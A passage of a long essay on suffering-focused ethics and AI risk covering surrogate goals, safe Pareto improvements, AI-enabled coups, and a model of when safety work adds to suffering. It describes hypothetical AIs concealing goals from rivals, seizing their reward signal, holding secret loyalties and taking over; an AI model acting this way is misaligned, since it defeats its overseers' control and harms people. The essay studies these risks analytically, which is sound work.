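In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving an AI an extra goal that its makers don't care about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. In the bargaining game, the makers would have the aligned AI count the creation of such spheres as a loss of 20 units, the same as the torment. The rival could then threaten to make spheres, and the AI would respond just as it would have to the original threat. Every number in the table stays the same, but if bargaining fails, the rival makes platinum spheres and nobody suffers.

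The rival has to believe that the AI really has the new goal, or it will threaten torment as before. Convincing the rival may be hard, because an AI that now wants to prevent platinum spheres has a strong incentive to hide that goal. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start.

The surrogate threat also has to take the rival about as many resources to carry out as the original one. If the spheres take 2 units to make, the rival would rather stick with torment, which takes 1. If they take half a unit, it would switch, but extortion would become more attractive, because threats would be worth making until the AI refused 89% of the time, up from 80%. In practice, the AI's makers may not know these amounts. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much following through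 would hurt it, for instance through damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties.

A surrogate goal also doesn't stop the rival from taking star systems, which it might use in ways that cause suffering as a side effect. And an AI that truly hates the spheres might deflect threats about them onto a third goal, or drop the surrogate goal altogether, as Yudkowsky feared an AI would do with a decoy. Baumann thinks an AI could be made to value keeping its goals as they are, but he isn't sure how to do that without blocking changes that later turn out to be wise.

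Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's owner. In one, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business unless the owner leaves the market. In the surrogate version, the competitor threatens to burn the $100 instead. The agent should give in to both threats equally often.

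Telling the model about its surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods came close to the target. One fine-tuned the model on its own answers to ordinary threats. The other used three separate conversations, in which the model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without knowing it had been changed. Hiding the change matters because a model that knows only banknotes are at stake may be less willing to give in.

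The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But the agents only had to choose between giving in and refusing, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. Oesterheld and colleagues measured how agents respond to threats, but not the harder question of whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

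### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army and demand the desert, or to arm itself and let the other country have it. If both demand it, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, and to treat conflicting demands by the leaders as being as bad as war. Each gives this instruction only if the other does too. The commissions now face a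 choice with the same incentives as before, so they should make the same decisions. If those decisions would have led to war, the leaders now make conflicting demands but no war follows.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the units of their payoffs. Both assumptions are weak by the standards of game theory. But real negotiators may care about the labels, and a general instructed to treat an awkward summit as being as bad as a war may still fear it less.

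Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes to see how often such deals are available. They found that deals were more common, and worth more, when the players could also pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which deal to choose, since the players could then haggle over the gains, a milder form of the original bargaining problem.

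A party may also demand more if it expects a failed negotiation to be harmless, and the other side may therefore refuse the deal. In a research agenda on these deals, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a remedy in which each side makes the same demands it would have made if the other had refused the deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines *renegotiation*, in which programs first bargain as usual and then replace a wasteful result with a better one. The paper gives conditions under which each party would want to take part. These results depend on assumptions about what each side believes, and on each side being able to check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances.

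The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because somebody could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

All these remedies rely on the threatener not wanting the suffering for its own sake. The paperclip maximizer would be equally willing to threaten to create platinum spheres if that worked as well, but a sadist would not be.

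### Cruel or fanatical rulers

Some people who own an aligned AI may intend harm. Gloor gives the example of religious fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. In his other example, the makers of the first superintelligent AI aren't cruel, but they give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of the new owners are psychopaths or enjoy watching others get hurt.

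Suppose eight billion people divide the Milky Way equally, and one in a million of them, or 8,000 people, fill their shares with tormented minds. At 10^25 minds per star, they would torment 2.5 × 10^30 minds. That is as many as in the earlier example, where one mind in a million suffered, but here each mind would suffer as much as its owner could make it suffer.

Giving the whole galaxy to one person chosen at random would produce the same expected number of victims, since that person would have a one-in-a-million chance of tormenting everybody. But people who seize power are not a random sample. In a 2020 essay on malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were behind some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could do far more damage with advanced technology. If those who succeed in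 seizing power are a thousand times more likely than average to be sadists, expected suffering from this source is a thousand times higher.

Most tyrants' cruelty would still fall far short of an s-risk. A ruler who tormented a billion enemies would need 10^20 years to match the generous estimate of 10^29 creature-years for all suffering in Earth's history. To reach that total sooner, the ruler would have to create new victims, and even with the full output of a single star, it would take about 10,000 years. So the danger comes mainly from people who want suffering without limit, such as a fanatic who believes in hell and decides to build one. Such people are presumably much rarer than ordinary tyrants.

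AI could make it easier for any of them to take power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. They warn about systems that are openly loyal to one leader and systems with secret loyalties built in. An AI might also keep a regime going after its founder's death, when tyrannies have often softened.

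### Whether safety work makes deliberate suffering more likely

The danger from threats between AIs seems greatest when some AIs are aligned and others aren't. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each have the same independent chance of being aligned with people who care about suffering. If that chance is 10%, the probability that exactly one is aligned is 18%. This probability rises to 50% when the chance is 50%, then falls back to 18% when the chance is 90%. Mixed outcomes should be less common than this because developers copy each other's methods, so the chances aren't independent.

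The risk remains even if no AI is aligned or all of them are. With no aligned AI, a misaligned one could still threaten the people it hadn't yet overpowered, though it would have little reason to continue once it had won. Two AIs that faithfully served hostile governments could also threaten each other's citizens. But even with a mismatched pair, nobody is tormented unless the weaker or more compassionate side refuses to give in and every remedy fails. Carried-out threats on an astronomical scale therefore seem fairly unlikely, although nobody has a sound way to estimate their probability.

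The effect of safety research on the risk from cruel rulers is clearer. A sadist can't command a superintelligent AI that nobody can control, and a misaligned AI that takes over removes human tyrants along with everyone else. Research that only makes AI more obedient therefore raises this risk. Research can also lower it by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power, or by finding ways to detect hidden loyalties.

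Some measures that reduce one of these dangers make the other worse. Clifton notes that a single dominant actor seems safer than several at first sight, because it has nobody left to fight. (He doubts that the full analysis is so simple, and Gloor adds that an AI from Earth might one day meet others in space.) But a would-be tyrant hopes to become that single dominant actor. Similarly, AI that lets people correct it guards against near misses, but whoever takes over the controls can make it serve them.

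## Comparing the futures: when safety work adds to suffering

When safety work prevents an AI takeover, people may keep control, or they may end up with an almost aligned AI and a near miss. Let *H* be the expected suffering if people keep control, counting the chance that they never expand, and let *N* be the expected suffering in a near miss. Let *M* be the suffering if a misaligned AI takes over and expands, and *p* the probability that it expands after taking over. Finally, suppose that a share *k* of the prevented takeovers become near misses and that people keep control in the rest. Safety work then adds to expected suffering when

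(1 − *k*)*H* + *kN* > *pM*

The left side is the suffering in the futures that safety work brings about, and the right side is the suffering that the prevented takeovers would have caused.

Suppose *H* is 40 units, *M* is 100, *N* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.9. These numbers come from no published estimate and only show how the model behaves. A takeover then causes 90 expected units. If people kept control every time, each prevented takeover would save 50 units. If one in ten became a near miss, the left side would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 136, and safety work would do harm. The two sides are equal when

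*k* = (*pM* − *H*)/(*N* − *H*) = 50/960 ≈ 5.2%

With these numbers, safety work reduces suffering if fewer than about one in 19 prevented takeovers turn into near misses. But if *H* is 120, safety work adds to suffering even when *k* is zero, because human control then causes more suffering than the 90 units a takeover would cause.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Each row below changes one of the starting numbers and leaves the others alone.

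| Change | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|
| none | 5.2% |
| *H* rises from 40 to 80 | 1.1% |
| *H* rises from 40 to 120 | none: the work adds to suffering at any *k* |
| *M* rises from 100 to 200 | 14.6% |
| *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 1.0% |
| *N* falls from 1,000 to 200 | 31% |
| *N* rises from 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.5% |

The most important comparison is between *H* and *pM*. If human control is worse, safety work won't reduce suffering even with no near misses. If human control is better, whether safety work reduces suffering depends on how common and how bad near misses are.

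People who focus on suffering can reasonably hold estimates of *H* and *M* that differ by enormous factors. In the earlier single-galaxy example, the human civilization had ten thousand times as many sufferers as the indifferent AI, which ran few minds. On those figures, safety work clearly adds to suffering. Tomasik's made-up totals are much closer, at 228.2 for human values and 210 for an uncontrolled AI. If people have an 80% chance of expanding and the AI has a 95% chance, *H* is about 183 and *pM* is about 200. If a near miss is ten times as bad as a typical uncontrolled AI, the break-even *k* is then only 0.9%.

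Someone unsure about *H* can use its average. If 40 and 120 seem equally likely, the average is 80 and the break-even *k* is 1.1%. So a person could think there is an even chance that human control would be worse than a takeover, and still find that preventing takeovers reduces expected suffering, provided near misses are rare enough.

The model also assumes that prevented takeovers end either in a near miss or in human control. Gloor thinks most flawed attempts at alignment would cause about as much suffering as an ordinary misaligned AI. Suppose half of the prevented takeovers become flawed outcomes of this kind, at 100 units each, except that one flawed outcome in a hundred is a near miss. Expected suffering is then

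0.5 × 40 + 0.495 × 100 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 74.5

Safety work still helps, but it saves 15.5 units per takeover instead of 50. It would do harm if a near miss caused more than 4,100 units.

Averages like these can depend almost entirely on the worst cases. According to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), future suffering probably follows a power law, in which a few rare scenarios account for most of the total, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. If so, studying typical near misses would reveal little about *N*. Studying typical misaligned AIs would likewise reveal little about *M*, since many might create no minds at all and a few might create a great many.

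### Why preventing a pandemic is different

If a pandemic killed everyone and nobody else expanded, preventing it would add nearly all of *H*, or 40 units with the starting numbers. If others had a 10% chance of expanding and would cause 100 units of suffering by doing so, preventing the pandemic would add 30 units. It would reduce suffering only if that chance were above 40%.

Someone who accepts the starting numbers can therefore think that preventing an AI takeover reduces suffering while preventing human extinction with no successor increases it. Someone who puts *H* at 120 will think both add to suffering. Preventing the takeover adds 30 units when *k* is zero, while preventing the pandemic adds up to 120, so for this person the objection to pandemic prevention is up to four times as strong as the objection to AI safety.

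In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala describes a case that combines the two risks. Another technology is about to destroy humanity, and the only hope is to switch on a powerful AI that may not work as intended. Sotala thinks switching it on might be a bad idea if the AI has a sizable chance of causing astronomical suffering, even though people will die otherwise. In the model, the alternative to using the AI is close to zero suffering, so even a small chance of a near miss counts heavily against using it.

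### What the model leaves out

The model counts only suffering. Someone who also values happiness has to subtract the happiness in each future, at whatever exchange rate they accept, and this will usually favor human control. The model also leaves out the deaths of people alive today, which matter on almost any moral view.

It also leaves out the threats that a misaligned AI might make against an aligned one. That harm comes from the combination of the two, so valuing each separately misses it.

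Safety work can also have unintended effects. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) separates two questions: whether a change, such as making takeovers less likely, would be good, and whether a particular project would bring about that change without doing greater harm in some other way. A safety technique might make AI companies complacent and so make a takeover more likely. Or it might prevent a takeover but leave the world open to a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

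There are no estimates for most of the inputs. When a reader asked Gloor whether anyone had assigned even rough probabilities to the outcomes he had mapped, he replied that nobody had done so in any principled way. But he thought very good futures were much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilization would be trying to bring about the good ones, while the worst would happen only if things went wrong in very specific ways. That is some reason to think *k* is small. Sotala also knew of no formal comparison of how likely s-risks and extinction are.

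*Quotes*, a post that collects warnings about safety work backfiring, questions whether anybody can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without making an arbitrary choice. Suppose we know only that the model's *k* is between 1% and 10%. The midpoint is 5.5%, which is above the break-even point, so safety work would be harmful. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that might be wrong by a large factor, is 3.2%, which is below the break-even point, so safety work would be helpful. Nothing in the evidence favors either average.

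This is a serious objection to a verdict on AI safety as a whole. It is weaker against projects that mainly make a particular future less bad, because those can help whether *H* or *pM* is larger.

### Giving AI human values, or keeping it correctable

To compare kinds of work, suppose there is a 68% chance of human control, a 30% chance of takeover and a 2% chance of a near miss. These probabilities are invented, and so are the starting values for each outcome. With them, total expected suffering is 27.2 + 27 + 20 = 74.2 units. Different projects would change it as follows.

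| Effect of the work | Change in expected suffering |
|---|---|
| one percentage point moves from takeover to human control | −0.5 |
| one point moves from near miss to human control | −9.6 |
| one point moves from near miss to takeover | −9.1 |
| suffering under human control halves | −13.6 |
| suffering after a takeover halves | −13.5 |
| suffering in a near miss halves | −10 |

The table doesn't compare how hard these changes would be, and halving the suffering in every human future might be far harder than moving one percentage point. But the table does show why someone who focuses on suffering might care more about which failures occur than how many.

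Work on giving AI human values can prevent takeovers, but it probably has the highest *k*, because an AI needs something close to human values before it can get them disastrously wrong. In the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, one participant asks whether this makes value learning risky, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behavior. The participant worries that the AI might learn to represent outcomes worse than extinction and then pursue them. Another participant agrees, but adds that many other factors complicate the question.

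Even when an AI has the values its builders intended, *H* depends on what those values are. Gloor gives the example of an AI built to maximize happiness minus suffering, with no regard for other moral views. All else equal, it would prefer to avoid suffering. But if keeping its worker machines from suffering meant creating fewer happy minds, it might be as willing as a paperclip maximizer to use machines that suffer. He suggests that if the same AI cooperated with people who want less suffering, it might prevent most of this suffering by giving up no more than 15% of the happy simulations it could otherwise run.

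An AI that people can correct gives them longer to notice a mistake, which should lower *k*. Gloor also favors approaches in which an AI does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time, rather than what the overseer would approve of immediately. He suggests that developers might first build an AI with limited effects on the world, meant to increase stability and prevent arms races while people work out what to do next. Like the limited AI that Yudkowsky proposed, it wouldn't need a full description of human values.

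Keeping an AI correctable does little by itself to reduce *H*. It gives the AI's controllers more time to reconsider how they treat digital minds, but they can ignore the question.

### Fail-safe measures

In his 2016 paper, Gloor calls a measure fail-safe if it reduces the suffering an AI causes when control fails. He argues that a near-perfect future requires the right people to build the first superintelligent AI, describe good values well enough, work out how to put them into the AI, and probably solve some basic problems about how it should make decisions. Avoiding the worst futures might require much less, because many more outcomes would count as success.

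The comparison above supports this. Turning a near miss into human control prevents 960 units of suffering, and turning it into an ordinary takeover prevents 910. Almost 95% of the benefit therefore comes from making the failure less terrible, even though people still lose control.

One of Gloor's proposals is to give the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal, which it would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety checks. In the interview, Sotala suggests that the backup goal could be to buy time for people to solve alignment more carefully. It is hard to choose checks that people with different values can accept, and to make sure the switch happens in the right circumstances. A check that didn't detect misery in the minds the AI created wouldn't trigger the backup when it was most needed.

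Gloor also proposes "dummy goals" for research teams that take few precautions. These would be easy to program, interesting enough for measuring progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent during a test. The proposal made more sense when researchers expected to write an AI's goal by hand. Developers of language models shape behavior through training, so they have no single written goal to swap for a harmless one.

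He also suggests finding out which kinds of AI would cause the most suffering if control failed, and concentrating safety work on those. His main example is AI with goals that are easy to satisfy. A paperclip maximizer's goal is to turn nearly everything into paperclips, so it has a reason to limit the resources it uses for simulations and workers. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip has no other use for a galaxy, so it might devote almost all of it to computing that helps it predict threats. If the maximizer uses 1% of its resources for computing, the protector could use up to 100 times as much.

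He worries that AIs trained by reinforcement learning might behave like the protector. Such an AI might take control of its reward signal, set it to the maximum, and use the rest of the universe to guard it. If so, *M* would be unusually high for this kind of AI, and preventing it from taking over would be especially valuable. But he notes that an easily satisfied AI might also be easier to bargain with, and might trade its spare resources to AIs that want more paperclips.

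Gloor warns that none of this should speed up the development of AI, especially the kinds that are hard to control. Sotala adds that designs without a complete description of human values might make an AI harder to extort, since a rival couldn't threaten it with something it has no concept of. This is in addition to making a reversed goal less dangerous. Such designs would probably be difficult with language models.

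The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent experiments apply similar thinking to language models. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks. The Center's researchers contributed to the original work on emergent misalignment and led work on inoculation prompting, a technique that steers what a model generalizes from its training. The technique can prevent emergent misalignment, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that it also worked against misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat for reward. The Center has also studied whether models become spiteful when trained on games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A spiteful AI would accept a loss to make someone else worse off, so preventing spite could reduce the worst outcomes even if the AI's other goals remained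 wrong.

### Cooperation between AIs, and governance

Research on bargaining between AIs could lower *H*, *M* and *N*, because threats and wars could add suffering to any of these futures. This research can be useful without making human control more likely, so people can support it whether they think *H* is larger or smaller than *pM*.

The main current project concerns safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) calls them one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. The Center held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do to make these improvements more likely, published a research agenda in April, and has begun testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule them out. It says that having so few people limits its progress. It is also studying when efforts to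 promote these improvements might undermine them, so the worry about backfiring applies here too.

Gloor thinks AI policy is particularly good for downside-focused views because careful and cooperative development leaves less reason to rush. A rule that slows a reckless project could prevent a takeover without anyone putting human values into an AI, so the model's *k* should be lower than for work on value learning.

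But most governance work leaves open what people will do with AI once they control it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a research field that would study how to change existing policies, often designed with national security or extinction in mind, so that they reduce more suffering. It lists animals, the distant future and artificial suffering as subjects that current policy tends to neglect. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a paper from July 2026, similarly urges developers and policymakers to assess how their AI systems affect suffering, and also calls for responsible human control. These proposals mainly aim to lower *H*. Whether they would work depends on governments, which have so far shown little interest in nonhuman suffering.

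Rules to protect digital minds would lower *H* most directly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and wants a strict ban on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A ban might prevent a good deal of suffering while people can't yet recognize it in a machine, but it couldn't bind a misaligned AI that had taken over, so *M* would stay the same.

Lowering *H* also strengthens the case for preventing takeovers. If protections cut *H* from 40 to 20, replacing a takeover with human control would save 70 units instead of 50, and the break-even *k* would rise from 5.2% to 7.1%. Someone who worries that safety work preserves a cruel civilization therefore has a reason to make that civilization less cruel, since doing so would reduce the worry.

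Safety work may harm digital minds. Researchers deceive models in tests, penalize them during training and shut them down. If some models can suffer, these methods could be wrong in themselves. The number of minds involved would be tiny compared with a galaxy's population, but the habits people form now might carry over to how they treat far more minds later.

### Slowing AI development

Proposals to slow AI became prominent in 2026. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to tell the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", warning that the Senate would otherwise act (MINT Research, *AI Buildout and Political Power*, 2026). The statement "Pacing the Frontier", whose text Jack Clark of Anthropic has published, asks for less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the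 frontier of automated AI development", which would make it possible to slow down later. Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

Delay alone has almost no effect on total suffering. If a civilization lasts a billion years, starting ten years later removes one part in a hundred million. How people use the time matters more. On the figures above, a pause that shifts five percentage points of probability from takeover to human control reduces suffering by 2.5 units. If a less careful developer uses the pause to catch up and the five points shift the other way, it adds 2.5 units. If people use the pause to adopt protections that halve *H*, suffering falls by 13.6 units, more than five times as much as in the first case. But a pause doesn't make anyone care about digital minds, and many of its supporters may have no interest in the subject.

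In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, on nearly every impartial moral view as well as on suffering-focused ones. He adds that even if a pause were desirable and feasible, other projects might do more good, such as safety work aimed at the worst cases or persuading more people to prioritize s-risks.

Someone who worries about suffering may find it easier to justify delaying AI than a typical supporter of the total view would. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that people who want to delay AI for safety often rely on moral assumptions that aren't part of strict utilitarianism. But it allows that a utilitarian could consistently favor delay if misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering, which corresponds to a large *M* in the model.

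### Speeding it up

Faster, less careful AI development could increase suffering even if human control would be worse than a takeover, because rushed work might also produce more near misses. With *H* at 120, moving five percentage points from human control to takeover reduces suffering by 1.5 units, but moving just half a percentage point from human control to near misses would add 4.4 units, almost three times as much. With *H* at 40, both changes add suffering, for a total of 7.3 units.

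Less alignment work could instead reduce the number of near misses if the world is still on the rising part of Tomasik's curve. But faster development would also leave less time to protect digital minds or negotiate between rivals, and any comparison would have to include those harms. Errors in very few inputs would be enough for acceleration to increase suffering greatly, and nobody knows those inputs well.

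Some safety work speeds up AI, intentionally or not. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. For example, the method Ziegler and colleagues used to train GPT-2 on human preferences later helped turn language models into useful commercial products. Nielsen thinks the main danger from superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, and not only the chance that it escapes control. The effect of such a catastrophe on total suffering would depend on whether anyone survived it, as with a pandemic.

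A technique that makes AI both safer and more useful may prevent some takeovers, but it may also make all the futures arrive sooner, when people are less prepared for them. Work that reduces the worst failures without making a product more capable, such as testing for spite, mostly avoids this problem.

### Verdicts on AI safety as a whole

Gloor concluded in 2018 that, for downside-focused views, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive by default, and strongly positive when researchers take great care to avoid the worst outcomes. The model gives a rough idea of how both could be true. If *k* is near its break-even value, alignment work has little effect on expected suffering, because the takeovers it prevents roughly offset the near misses it creates. If researchers push *k* close to zero, nearly all the benefit of preventing takeovers remains.

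Gloor was fairly optimistic that researchers would do this. Keeping AI correctable, gaining time and looking for unexpected ways to fail are sensible whether someone wants to avoid hell or reach utopia, and caution makes sense when a problem is unfamiliar. But he thought the two aims might conflict if AI seemed likely to arrive soon, because researchers in a hurry might accept a higher risk of terrible failure for a better chance of success. "Pacing the Frontier" says AI companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research, so AI seems much more likely to arrive soon than it did in 2018.

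DiGiovanni gave the closest thing to an updated verdict in November 2025, and it is less favorable. He wrote that it is unclear whether space colonization by humans would be better than colonization by misaligned AI. He argues that these broad categories could differ in many systematic ways, especially given the possibility of alien civilizations. He gives this as an example of an aim that isn't robustly good, but doesn't conclude that safety work does harm.

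Suffering-focused organizations have put more effort into choosing among kinds of safety work. In 2016, Gloor wrote that his institute had at first focused too much on whether AI safety was good overall, a question he had come to think might matter less. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks work through the AI safety community, leading AI companies and government safety institutes. By mid-2026, the center had decided to narrow its experimental work to malevolent personas. It also supports research on when and how interventions reduce s-risks without backfiring, though much of that work remains unpublished.

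A participant in the forum discussion of s-risks and safety work, who had spent a lot of time on AI safety, warns that people like him are probably biased toward believing that their work does good. He still favors reducing risks from AI because he thinks people know too little to judge the distant future now and should aim for a long period of careful reflection first. For someone focused on suffering, that argument works only if the people who reflect come to care about suffering and have the power to act on what they decide.

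## What the view asks people to do

Suffering-focused writers reject sabotage and violence, though some of their reasons are stronger than others. Yet someone who shares their views and concludes that AI safety work adds to future suffering might seem to have a reason to obstruct it, or even to welcome human extinction. Critics have long treated this as a decisive objection to suffering-focused views.

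### The world-destruction objection

*From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) credits the philosopher Karl Popper with first suggesting negative utilitarianism as an alternative to classical utilitarianism. In 1958 R. N. Smart replied with a two-page paper, *Negative utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would prevent all later suffering, so a view aimed only at reducing suffering seems to require its use, but most people would call that wicked. Smart considered adding other principles, such as "No tyranny", but thought they didn't fully solve the problem.

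Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings who had more well-being, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. So someone who likes utilitarian theories can't choose traditional over negative utilitarianism merely because the negative version permits killing everyone.

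Digital minds illustrate the parallel. Suppose an AI could replace eight billion people with 10^25 minds, Bostrom's figure for how many one star could support, and each new mind's life were worth 1 unit. Even if each person killed lost a life worth a million units, the total loss would be 8 × 10^15 units, and the gain would be over a billion times larger.

Smart's ruler needs only a weapon, while the traditional utilitarian also needs better replacements for the victims, which nobody can make today. Traditional utilitarians also count the good lives that the victims lose, even if they think something else outweighs that loss. An absolute negative utilitarian doesn't count it at all, however much the victims valued being alive.

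I think Knutsson is right that the objection gives traditional utilitarians little advantage, since both theories permit killing everyone when that produces a better total. But his answer doesn't work against someone who thinks it is wrong to kill people for a better total, because that person can reject both theories. According to Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, some philosophers worried about this add human rights to negative utilitarianism as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world. They can then rank an empty world above the present one and still forbid the ruler to use the weapon.

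### Pettigrew's argument from risk

People who give happiness and suffering equal weight may also favor extinction if they dislike risk. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) directs this argument at longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it go well. He grants them the total view, applied to human pleasure and pain, and questions only their assumption that people must maximize expected value.

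His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The two long futures at the extremes each have ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years. The last column applies a moderately risk-averse rule to his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under the risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
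| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The rule comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In ordinary expected value, the weight of an outcome is its probability, which equals the chance of getting at least that good an outcome minus the chance of getting a better one. Buchak first adjusts both chances with a function *R* that represents a person's attitude to risk:

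weight = *R*(chance of at least this outcome) − *R*(chance of a better outcome)

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which gives bad outcomes more weight and good outcomes less. His example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected value favors the gamble, 50 to 49. With the exponent at 1.5, the gamble is worth only about 35 species, so she takes the safe trip. Most people would consider that a reasonable choice.

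With the same attitude, the rule gives the long miserable future almost five times as much weight as the long happy one, even though the happy one is 100 times as likely. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. Expected value rises by about a billion units, but risk-weighted value falls by about 9 million. A donor with this attitude should therefore prefer Pettigrew's imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

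Aversion to risk has much the same effect here as a special concern for suffering. A donor using ordinary expected value with these figures would have to count suffering about 100 times as much as happiness to reach the same conclusion.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion might apply to people who don't mind risk. He imagines eight roped climbers at a dangerous section, where a fall by the leader would badly injure them all. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that five of the group would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who chooses for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the preferences of the more cautious. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor whose choice affects all of humanity should perhaps choose as a cautious person would.

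The philosopher Teru Thomas challenged Pettigrew with cases where this kind of reasoning overrides what everybody wants. Suppose Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. Under option A, Ann gets 12 units if a coin lands heads and loses 8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets nothing. Under option B, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1 unit for certain. Both prefer A. But B's total is 1 unit higher however the coin lands, so the risk-averse rule, applied to totals, selects B. Pettigrew replies that ordinary expected value would select B too. This is a good reply to longtermists who maximize expected totals, though it may make adding up totals look worse in general.

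Other objections concern the inputs. If art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the result reverses at an exponent of 1.5. At 1.6, it holds even if they make that future eight times as valuable. The result also reverses fairly quickly if both charities spend part of their money on improving the future. Pettigrew finds that it holds for any probability of extinction but is much more sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were one in 100 million instead of one in ten million, the same cautious donor should pay to prevent extinction.

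The model also leaves out anything that might happen after extinction. An AI that killed everyone and then expanded might bring about something like the long miserable future, which would give a risk-averse person a strong reason to prevent the takeover. Pettigrew doesn't want readers to change where they donate, and says he doesn't know what to conclude overall. He expects many people to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' moral assumptions.

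### Whether extinction by AI would be bad

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone, including most people who want humanity to disappear, agrees that the process is bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or kills them early against their will. People disagree about what else matters.

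On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is bad too, because it rules out future happiness, art, the completion of scientific work or the memory of those who lived before. Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

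Torres applies these views to several ways an AI might end humanity, including one where it persuades everybody to stop having children.

| View | The AI persuades people not to have children | The AI kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | not bad | very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | very bad, because of what is lost | very bad, for that reason and because of the killing |
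| Pro-extinctionist | good | a terrible process, followed by a better state |

Pro-extinctionists don't usually approve of killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks humanity should die out only through people choosing not to have children. Torres finds almost no pro-extinctionists who advocate mass murder. The exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group.

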